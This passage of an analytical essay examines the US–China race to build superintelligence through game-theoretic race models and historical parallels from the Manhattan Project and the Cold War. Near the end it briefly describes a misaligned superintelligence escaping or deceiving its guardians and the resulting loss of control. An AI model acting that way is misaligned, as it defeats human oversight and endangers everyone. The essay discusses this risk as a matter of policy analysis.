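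Opponents of racing need fewer premises, but they still have to show that racing makes a loss of control substantially more likely, and that a country which holds back can influence its rival, whether by agreement, example or threat. Without the second claim, restraint may only change who causes the catastrophe. Tegmark can do without that claim only by assuming, like holders of the no-winner version, that control is bound to fail. Opponents can accept that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and the more powerful they think it is, the more they have to fear from losing control of it.

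Both sides accept that AI may become powerful enough to upset the military balance, that a permanent dictatorship would be a disaster, and that AI companies are too poorly protected against theft. They also agree that a close race is the most dangerous kind, because neither competitor can risk stopping. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want to escape it by getting further ahead, while Tegmark, Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want both countries to slow down.

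## Mathematical models of a race between developers

In a close race, each developer has an incentive to take slightly less care than its rival, which gives the rival a reason to take even less. How far this goes depends partly on how much each developer minds losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of both ideas. A journal published the paper in 2016, and several later papers extend the model.

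### Safety as a handicap

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, whatever precautions the losers took, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

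Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Most of the dispute between the survival-first and winner-first views is about the size of *e*, which equals 1 − *r* in the simple expected-value model, where *r* was the value of a rival-led future. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

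Suppose two teams both know that one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader took complete care, the laggard could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8. The leader therefore has to find the highest safety level at which the laggard gains nothing by undercutting it. At an enmity of 0.5, a safety level of 0.6 is too high. The laggard could win at just under 0.4, which it values at almost 0.4, while letting the leader win is worth only half of 0.6, or 0.3. If the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to the laggard, so the leader doesn't need to go any lower.

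The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent at an enmity of 1, 60 percent at an enmity of 0.5, and zero at an enmity of 0.2 or below. The more capable team wins in all these cases. When both teams know the size of the lead, caring more about who wins can therefore make a disaster more likely but does not change who wins.

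Enmity also affects whether the teams could agree to be careful. At an enmity of 0.5, a binding agreement to take complete care would raise the value of the race from 0.4 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the laggard. At an enmity of 1, the laggard would gain nothing by signing, because it considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. The leader would have to offer it something else, such as a share of the benefits.

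The formulas also give the average chance of disaster across all the capabilities two teams might have. The figures below use µ = 1, so the largest possible gap in capability counts as much as abandoning every precaution.

| Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

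In the model, lower enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. It helps least when each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that took every precaution might lose to an even weaker team that took fewer. The familiar worry about leaving the field to someone reckless therefore applies even when the teams hardly mind who wins.

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team then has an even chance of already being ahead, and if it is ahead, cutting precautions only adds danger. Knowing each other's capabilities can be safer or more dangerous than each team knowing only its own. At an enmity of 0.5 in the table, it is safer. But if µ is 2 and enmity is 1, the risk is 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both teams know both capabilities. Two strong teams that learn they are nearly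 level will cut precautions, whereas a strong team that doesn't know its rival's capability assumes it is probably ahead and cuts fewer.

Adding teams usually raises the risk. At an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83 percent when everyone's capability is public. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

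Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would reduce both enmity and the number of teams. They also suggest steering research toward methods that give a reckless team little advantage. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ for AI and the model assumes, for simplicity, that a developer loses speed in exact proportion to the safety it adds.

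### Luck and what rivals know

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds decisiveness, a measure of how reliably a higher score leads to victory. If a state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is about 52 percent when decisiveness is 1, 62 percent when it is 5, and 99 percent when it is 50.

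Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small edge does more to determine who finishes first. States then have more reason to sacrifice safety, because even a small sacrifice can noticeably improve their odds. Whether finishing first lets a country dominate others is a separate matter, which the model captures through enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity can be high either because two states are bitter rivals or because losing would badly damage a state's security. The stakes matter even between bitter rivals, who would not cut many corners to be first with a slightly better fighter jet. Someone who accepts Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage should therefore expect a more reckless race to build it.

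Adding luck also changes the finding about openness. When states learn each other's capabilities, some find they are far apart and compete less, while others find they are close and abandon safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger from close races outweighs the benefit only when decisiveness is high. In one of their simulations with high enmity, public information became the more dangerous condition once decisiveness passed about 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end.

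American and Chinese developers are months apart and publish test scores, so each knows roughly where the other stands, although either could hide an unreleased system. According to the model, this openness makes both less careful if decisiveness is now high, but helps if progress still depends mostly on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and they illustrate their results with historical cases instead of estimating it from data.

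States in the model also differ in how much they mind a disaster. The model assumes that democracies mind it more, partly because they tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. A democracy still skimps more on safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it has to respond to a less careful opponent. One country's greater concern about disaster therefore protects everyone less than one might hope.

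In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, does not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

These models let a state choose how careful to be but not whether to build. Models of a moratorium usually give it only two options, racing or holding back, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game did. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* uses nuclear weapons to illustrate the pessimistic case, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Building the weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that has them while its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. Each cell gives this country's payoff first and its rival's second.

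| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| This country builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each country does better by building, whether the other holds back (1 instead of 0) or builds (−1 instead of −2). Both therefore build and end up at −1, and neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless someone can enforce it.

A trust dilemma is another name for a stag hunt. The numbers below come from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*.

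| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| This country races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and racing can each sustain themselves. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be better than even. The more the two countries stand to lose from a race, the less certain each has to be that the other will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect inspection could be enough.

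Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma if one accepts the usual reasons for racing. Those reasons depend on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which means a sudden leap in capability and a way around nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence would mean, and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman take both assumptions from advocates of racing and work out what follows, without defending either.

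On those assumptions, a race threatens war, loss of control and dictatorship at home, as other opponents of racing argue. Katzke and Futerman add that the United States would struggle to avoid the threat of war. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but the data centers would be hard to hide. A rival that expected to win might not attack, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Rivals have more reason to use force unless they can steal the research, in which case the American lead disappears. If these dangers are serious enough, even racing alone would leave a state worse off than mutual restraint, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

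The argument works against anyone who expects superintelligence to bring total victory. It is weaker against someone who wants a lead for ordinary military and commercial reasons, since a rival would not risk war to prevent a modest disadvantage. It also depends on both governments seeing the danger. If one government thinks control will be easy and expects no attack, its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma and it will race. The other will then race too, even if it would have preferred a moratorium.

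Katzke and Futerman give an example in which concern for survival still leads to racing. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. Inspections that cut the chance of China building it to 5 percent would reverse the decision without changing anyone's values.

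### How much risk changes the game

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates how risky superintelligence must be for the race to stop being a prisoner's dilemma. If nobody builds it, each side gets 0. A country that builds it alone either wins or loses control of it, which dooms everyone. If doom is as bad as winning is good, building alone is tempting until the chance of doom reaches 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, a country that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too.

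The post partly replied to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates. Ash had argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", and pointed out that a country that loses the race to superintelligence cannot retaliate as it could after a nuclear attack. The threshold in the post does not depend on how terrible losing would be, because a country that trusts its rival to hold back does not fear losing.

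How bad losing would be still affects how much a country needs to trust its rival. Suppose the chance of doom is 20 percent, doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If losing were five times as bad, that threshold would rise to 71 percent. Countries that fear the wrong winner can still reach an agreement in this model, but it would be much easier to wreck.

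In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar dividing line for AGI. In their model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, and both suffer a shared harm if either accelerates. Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. Before counting the shared harm, accelerating then gains the country 20 percent of the 60-point difference between first and second, or 12. If the shared harm is below 12, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 12, they can sustain mutual restraint, though they could also get stuck in mutual acceleration.

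The report also covers a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Countries can then punish a cheat by accelerating in later rounds, which helps deter cheating as long as they value the income they earn from cooperating along the way. But this works only if they can detect cheating and later rounds are likely. Once both sides think AGI could arrive in the next round, they have much less future cooperation to lose by cheating, which is a reason to negotiate early.

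### When a self-interested state would accept a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* combines several of these ideas in a model of two states that each choose to race or to pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if it paused. A state that pauses moves more slowly but can still win, so the model assumes that enough care would make superintelligence safe. Anyone who thinks present methods would fail no matter how careful the builder was has reason to reject that assumption.

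A safe win is worth 1. A loss to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, *W*, so it is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be much larger than 1. The last quantity is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The figures below assume two equally capable states and a winner that takes everything.

| Uncertainty | Both race if *C* is | Trust dilemma if *C* is | Both pause if *C* is |
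|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Moderate (0.2) | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |

When uncertainty is low, a state races regardless of what its rival does if the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the gap between defeat and victory. If the first gap is more than 8.9 times the second, the state pauses regardless of what its rival does. Between those ratios, it prefers to do the same as its rival. Uncertainty favors restraint because a state that is unsure how to win the sprint gains less by taking risks.

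The winner's advantage and the cost of catastrophe affect these results only through *W*/(1 + *C*), which is the same as enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*. At low uncertainty, equally matched states race when enmity is above about 0.39 and pause when it is below about 0.10. On a scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and a state's own victory is worth 100, the state pauses unconditionally only if it values a rival-led future at 90 or more. A state that values that future at 60 will race, even with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

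When one state has a lead, either it alone or both states may pause, depending on *C*. Suppose the lead is 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by racing, and *C* is 2. The leader would rather pause, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard would rather race, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The paper calls this outcome subversion, and it supports the fear that a responsible leader's restraint would only encourage a less responsible rival. But the laggard would pause as well if *C* were above about 3.6, whereas equally matched states need a *C* of 8.9.

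*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments increasingly perceive the danger, and cites open letters, polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed it. These are signs of concern, but none shows how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing the race, and the model's result depends on that comparison.

### Why other models end in a race

Some models reach much more pessimistic conclusions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each side's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Because safety work slows capability growth, both sides cut it to the lowest workable level. But the formula includes no penalty for a disaster, which makes this result almost inevitable. The model describes governments that care about relative power and treat the danger as too distant to count.

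*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does include a disaster, but players in its model rush to deploy no matter how large the disaster is. The model puts the same catastrophic loss into every player's payoff, so the loss cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. Standard investment theory, by contrast, implies that a firm should wait when a mistake would cause a very large loss. The model's reasoning is a mathematical form of the argument for racing at a 95 percent risk of extinction, and it likewise fails if a player's own restraint can make the catastrophe less likely.

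*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only after Root adds risks that threaten both countries, such as misalignment and misuse.

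A government can therefore use the models to see which beliefs would make racing rational and whether its own position is consistent. For example, an official who thinks superintelligence is 20 percent likely to kill everyone, and that extinction is far worse than defeat, cannot consistently say that rivalry alone makes a moratorium impossible. But the models cannot show whether the 20 percent is right or how bad the rival's rule would be, because modelers supply those numbers as assumptions.

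### Firms, inspectors and leaders

Most of these models treat each country as a single player and leave out the companies competing inside it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking firms choose their speed from moment to moment, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. When the firms are level, they pause if AI is only slightly more capable than safety research can handle and race if it is far more capable. Faster progress in safety, a greater danger of disaster and more patient owners all favor pacing. At intermediate levels of danger, the same two firms could settle into either pacing or racing, and even very fast progress in safety does not rule out racing.

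This suggests that firms might slow down without a government forcing them to, provided they start early. But it covers only two firms. If Anthropic and OpenAI had reached such an understanding, Google could still have broken it. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would not by itself stop the three firms from racing each other.

A payoff table also usually omits the risks of inspection, above all that it could expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be smaller for superintelligence, because a state could train its largest models in different data centers from those that run its military systems, at least until developers learn to spread training across many sites.

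Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes riskier when the losing side's AI is dangerous too, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. In the discussion of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, its author argued that this danger could instead make restraint more attractive, since joining the race would add a second risk of catastrophe. The results differ because states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model can choose only how carefully to run their projects, while a government that can abandon its project altogether has a better option.

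Finally, the interests of decision-makers can differ from those of the countries they represent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that an American administration faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a policy that pays off later. One commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* raised a more personal motive. A leader or executive who would otherwise die of old age could live for a very long time if superintelligence arrives soon. Someone in that position might accept a risk of catastrophe that most of the country's younger citizens would refuse. A payoff table that treats "the United States" or "China" as a single player would not show this difference.

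## Historical cases: the atomic bomb and the Cold War

The atomic bomb project and the Cold War are the closest historical parallels to the present dispute over AI. During the Second World War, a group of physicists had to estimate the chance of catastrophe, rather than assume it as one does in a mathematical model, while they believed they were racing Nazi Germany. After the war, philosophers and politicians argued for decades over whether avoiding Soviet rule was worth the risk of nuclear war.

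### Whether the first bomb might ignite the air

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb would work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what such a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the neighboring air hot enough to fuse too, the reaction might spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb program, the Manhattan Project. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, the project's chief theorist, told this story.

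Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later worked through the problem in detail. The reaction could spread through the air only if each newly heated region gained energy faster than it lost it. Fusing nuclei would supply energy, but hot electrons would radiate it away as light, which would escape because air is transparent. Where measurements were missing, the three physicists assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei reacted nearly every time they touched. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. At extreme temperatures they did so by a factor of only about 1.6, but reaching those temperatures would have taken a bomb far larger than any then planned. Even then, a further loss of energy would have stopped the reaction.

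Their technical report, dated 1946, a year after the first test, ends by recommending more work because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence was thin. Bethe always insisted that the physicists had settled the question before the test. The report stayed secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, so for years the public knew about the scare mainly from a magazine.

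That magazine was The American Weekly, which in 1959 published the novelist Pearl Buck's interview with Compton. Buck quoted him as saying that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". She also reported a number, but later accounts of it disagree. In Horgan's version, Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds of disaster were slightly less than one in three million. In Nautilus' version, he decided beforehand that the project should go ahead only if the odds were below three in a million, a limit nine times as high as Horgan's figure.

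Neither version is firm evidence of what Compton thought during the war. He was recalling a conversation from more than 15 years earlier, and Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that no probability was involved, since ignition was "simply impossible". He also thought Compton had kept worrying because he had never seen the calculations.

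If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, it was very strict. Suppose that the bomb would have raised the chance of an Allied victory from 80 to 90 percent, and that a Nazi-led future would have been worth half as much as an Allied one. In the simple expected-value model, building the bomb would then have been worthwhile at any extinction risk up to about 5 percent, more than 10,000 times Compton's limit. The model would produce his limit only if a Nazi victory hardly mattered, which he plainly did not believe. The limit makes more sense as a cap on the danger that anyone may impose on the world, though it is still less strict than the absolute version of the survival-first view.

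The project never had to give anything up to respect the cap on acceptable risk. Compton and Oppenheimer kept the work going while others checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the results favored continuing. They could wait for those results because only an explosion could have ignited the atmosphere, and the first explosion was three years away. On the eve of the test, Enrico Fermi was joking about the danger and taking bets on it. Nobody knows what the American government would have done if the physicists had found a risk of 1 percent.

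Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction in uranium might continue without limit, and did not get a clear answer. Speer later wrote that Hitler was not pleased by the thought that the earth might become a glowing star under his rule, though he sometimes joked about it. Germany's leaders gave up on building a bomb because their scientists doubted that they could finish one before the war ended, not because of this danger.

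### After the German bomb

Germany put its money into the V-2 rocket instead of an atomic bomb, so for most of the war the Americans were racing a country that had nearly stopped trying to build one. They did not know this until late 1944, when Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, joined the project only because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. He left at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb program. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who resigned on grounds of conscience. In a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rotblat recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Most often, they wanted to see whether the theory was right and thought the debate about using the bomb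 could wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, defended the scientists for starting work on the bomb, since they had good reason to think Germany was ahead. He also claimed that once Germany had lost, the great majority of them opposed using it on Japan, which is probably too generous. In a July 1945 poll of 150 scientists at Compton's Chicago laboratory, 46 percent, the largest share, chose a military demonstration in Japan and then another chance to surrender before any full use of the weapon. About a quarter preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers.

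In June 1945, seven scientists tried to prevent a nuclear arms race by sending the secretary of war the Franck Report. The report warned that without an international agreement, the race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. The scientists expected other countries to need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

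The project continued after the fear of a German bomb, which had started it, was gone. By then, the United States had built factories and trained thousands of people, and its leaders had a war to finish in the Pacific and a new rival to consider. Some of these were good reasons to continue. People were dying in the war with Japan every day, and someone who supported the bomb in 1945 was not necessarily acting out of habit. But nobody had decided in advance what evidence about Germany would be enough to stop the project, and when the evidence came, only one physicist left because of it.

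Supporters of an American race to build advanced AI often say that China leaves them no choice. If that is their real reason, they should be able to say what they would have to learn about China to change their minds. The Manhattan Project suggests that they should say so early, before a program takes on new purposes and many people's careers depend on it. It also shows how people can act on a guess about a rival as if it were evidence. Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing" but worked on it during the war because he assumed that German scientists would have had the same idea.

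### Russell and Hook

By 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and many people believed that a war between them could end human life. Between April and July, Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued in the magazine The New Leader over whether Communist rule would be worse than such a war. Russell had recently helped launch Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Time reported him as saying that disarmament would probably lead to Communist domination, and that this was preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. Christianity Today (1958) repeated the report as an example of intellectuals doing Moscow's work.

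Russell's central argument was that improvement remains possible as long as there are people. He wrote in 1961 that many dreadful tyrannies had existed, but people had eventually reformed them or swept them away. Even if Communism was as bad as its worst enemies said, later generations might make it better. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, he recalls using the Mongols as his example. Genghis Khan was horrible, but Kublai Khan, who ruled only a generation later, was admirable. Russell admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side and that the appeal to hope "was not a logical argument", though he expected most people to find it convincing.

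Russell's second argument did not depend on optimism about Communism. He argued that dying for a cause is noble if the death helps the cause, as it could when Patrick Henry asked for liberty or death during the American Revolution, but that a nuclear war could not produce liberty. He thought such a war might leave nobody alive, or a few bands of plunderers, or at best a set of harsh governments rationing whatever was left. Even Herman Kahn, a strategist who thought nuclear war could sometimes be justified, expected "disaster socialism" afterward.

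Russell also asked what right the superpowers had to kill people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the quarrel. In a 1959 book, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, he granted that abstract argument could hardly refute someone who preferred no world to a Communist one. But he said such a person should question their right to inflict "the death penalty" on everyone who disagreed. Jonathan Schell later took up this objection about consent.

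Hook (1962), returning to the debate in Partisan Review, called it "patently absurd" to say that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender. He was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the free world was prepared to fight one. Soviet leaders, he argued, did not want war because they expected to win without it, and they would attack only if they foresaw an easy victory. Announcing that the West would rather surrender than fight would therefore encourage the Kremlin to refuse any reasonable disarmament agreement and then to take over. Hook's statement of his position is more careful than the summary by his opponent Russell, who said Hook thought Soviet rule of the world so dreadful that human extinction would be better.

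Surrender would not guarantee survival either. Hook expected that China might one day get nuclear weapons and use them against the Soviet Union, so that people in the West could end up "both Red and Dead". Giving way to a rival therefore carries some extinction risk too, and a government has to estimate that risk rather than treat surrender as the safe policy.

Hook's best reply to Russell was about whether people could regain their freedom after surrendering. People who resisted Hitler could hope for help from countries that were still free. Hook pointed out that a Communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order a city to hand over its resistance movement or face immediate destruction. Everyone who had favored surrender in order to survive would then have the same reason to give up the resisters and to accept each later demand. A technology that makes conquest possible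 can also make the conqueror harder to remove, and Russell's examples of fallen tyrants all predate nuclear weapons.

Hook's moral argument is less persuasive. In *The Cold War and the West* he called it "a monstrous doctrine" that right and wrong mean nothing unless an action is certain to leave survivors. He compared it to saying that any bestial conduct is allowed in the rush for the lifeboats once all hands seem lost. He also imagined the people who had died fighting Hitler confronting survivors who then submitted to another despot, and asking why they had been expected to die fighting evils that others found tolerable. But those people risked their own lives so that others could go on living in freedom, and if everyone dies, nobody is left to enjoy it.

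Much of Russell and Hook's disagreement was about facts. Russell thought that nuclear war was likely if the confrontation continued and that it might kill everyone. Hook thought it unlikely if the West stayed armed, and called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a war would destroy all life. Russell's own position changed with the facts. In the 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb, he favored pressing the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, even by threatening war if necessary. In a typescript from December 1955, which *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* quotes, he credited nuclear weapons on both sides with keeping the peace. He aimed throughout to prevent a war that could destroy the world, which led him to support threats when only one side had the bomb and concessions when both did.

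### "Red or dead" in Partisan Review

Hook's 1962 essay was one of 15 replies to questions from the magazine's editors, who asked, among other things, whether the issues at stake in the Cold War were worth a nuclear war. The replies in *The Cold War and the West* (Arendt, Hook and colleagues, 1962) differed widely, but several contributors refused to choose between the slogans "better red than dead" and "better dead than red".

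The political philosopher Hannah Arendt compared choosing between "better dead than red" and "better red than dead" to trying to square the circle. She argued that people who used the first slogan forgot that risking one's own life for one's country and for posterity is very different from risking the existence of the species. She traced the old saying that death is better than slavery to a world in which people believed a slave was no longer fully human, which no modern liberal believed. But she thought the second slogan was no better, since it amounted to signing one's own death sentence before anyone had passed it.

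Arendt also suspected that neither side meant what it said. She thought those who preferred death to Communism privately expected civilization to survive with smaller losses than people feared, while those who preferred Communism privately expected that slavery would not be so bad. Similarly, in arguments about AI, someone who says that beating China is worth the risk of extinction often turns out to think the risk is tiny, and someone who says that survival comes first may be assuming that Chinese leadership would be bearable. A useful test is to ask each of them to answer again using the other's factual assumptions.

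The critic Irving Howe rejected both slogans. He conceded that people might one day have to make the extreme choice, but saw no point in making it in advance while other courses remained open. He wanted to contain Communism without seeking total victory, and to gain time for promising changes in both camps. Howe (1962) also rejected unilateral disarmament, and thought its supporters had barely considered how it would affect the balance of power.

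Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* did answer the question, and agreed with Russell. In this contributor's view, any ordinary person with a free choice would take a harsh life under Communism over death in a nuclear war. Someone serious about politics would choose it even more firmly, because a living person can agitate, go to prison in Siberia and perhaps die for a purpose. The obvious objection is Hook's picture of a regime that could threaten a whole city to get at its rebels.

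The most practical reply came near the end of *The Cold War and the West*, from a contributor who thought that declaring nuclear war unjustifiable settled very little. Nobody could abolish the knowledge of how to make the bomb, so some risk of nuclear war would always remain. The problem, in the contributor's view, was how to balance that risk against the risk of Communist expansion. Putting the risk of war first did not mean ignoring the risk of expansion, but the arms race might already have reached the point where the West could reduce the first only by accepting more of the second. This is close to the weighted version of the survival-first view, which compares how likely each disaster is under different policies.

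Calling the choice false was good advice in 1962 because there were other policies to try. It is not a general answer, because those policies may still lower one risk a little by raising the other a little.

### Why neither disaster happened

The diplomat George Kennan said in an interview that it was better to be red than dead. The article *Civil Defense* replied that the United States had so far shown that it need not be either. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without having conquered the West or fought a nuclear war.

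Deterrence was part of the reason the Cold War did not become a nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough weapons to destroy the other after any attack, and neither tried to disarm its rival by force. Arms control also helped, though it came slowly. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two governments set up a direct communications link, and in 1963 they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Treaties in 1972 limited missile defenses and froze the number of missile launchers, and a 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles. The two governments distrusted each other but signed all of these agreements because each could check most of what the other did.

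The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war partly by luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Reportedly, the captain wanted to fire it, but Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, persuaded him not to. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches.

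The outcome of the Cold War gives some support to both sides of the old debate. Hook said that an armed West would avoid both war and surrender, and it did. Russell said that tyrannies change, and Soviet rule ended after about 70 years. But it ended while rich, free countries still existed outside it, so it is poor evidence about whether a worldwide tyranny would end.

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but this does not prove that the risk was never very high. About 42 years passed between the first Soviet bomb and the end of the Soviet Union. The chance of getting through those years without a nuclear war depends on the risk in each year, assumed here to be constant for simplicity.

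| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 42 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 2% | 43% |
| 5% | 12% |

The peaceful outcome is evidence against a risk of nuclear war as high as 5 percent a year, but it does little to distinguish 0.1 percent from 1 percent, because peace would be unsurprising under either. Yet at 1 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear war at some point was about one in three, and a government that accepted that risk would have been taking an enormous gamble. Hook's prediction came true, but it probably would have even if he had badly underestimated the danger. A longer record would narrow the range of plausible risks, though Daily Philosophy's *Philosophy and Nuclear Weapons* notes that no number of peaceful years guarantees another.

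The risk of extinction is also hard to estimate from past survival. Car insurers can estimate the risk of a crash because they can count the drivers who crash as well as those who don't. But whether the risk of extinction had been 1 percent or 90 percent, everyone able to ask about it would find that humanity had survived. This matters less for nuclear war, which some people would probably survive, than for a danger that would kill everyone. A few years of building more powerful AI systems without disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the next one was safe, especially if it was the first that could kill everyone.

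Near misses are more informative than survival alone because they show how events almost went wrong. However, they are hard to count. One historian may see Petrov's decision as a lucky escape, while another may see it as a trained officer doing his job.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear weapons have no goals. They can explode by accident, but they don't try to escape or deceive the people guarding them, as a misaligned superintelligence might. The danger in the Cold War came from what people might do with the weapons, and threats worked because those people wanted to live. Hook could argue that readiness to fight made war less likely, but a country's readiness to build superintelligence doesn't make it less likely that the system will be misaligned, and a misaligned system might not care about any threat people could make. If the people who fear loss of control are right, the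 first country to have superintelligence might not survive, even without a rival, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union both survived having the bomb.

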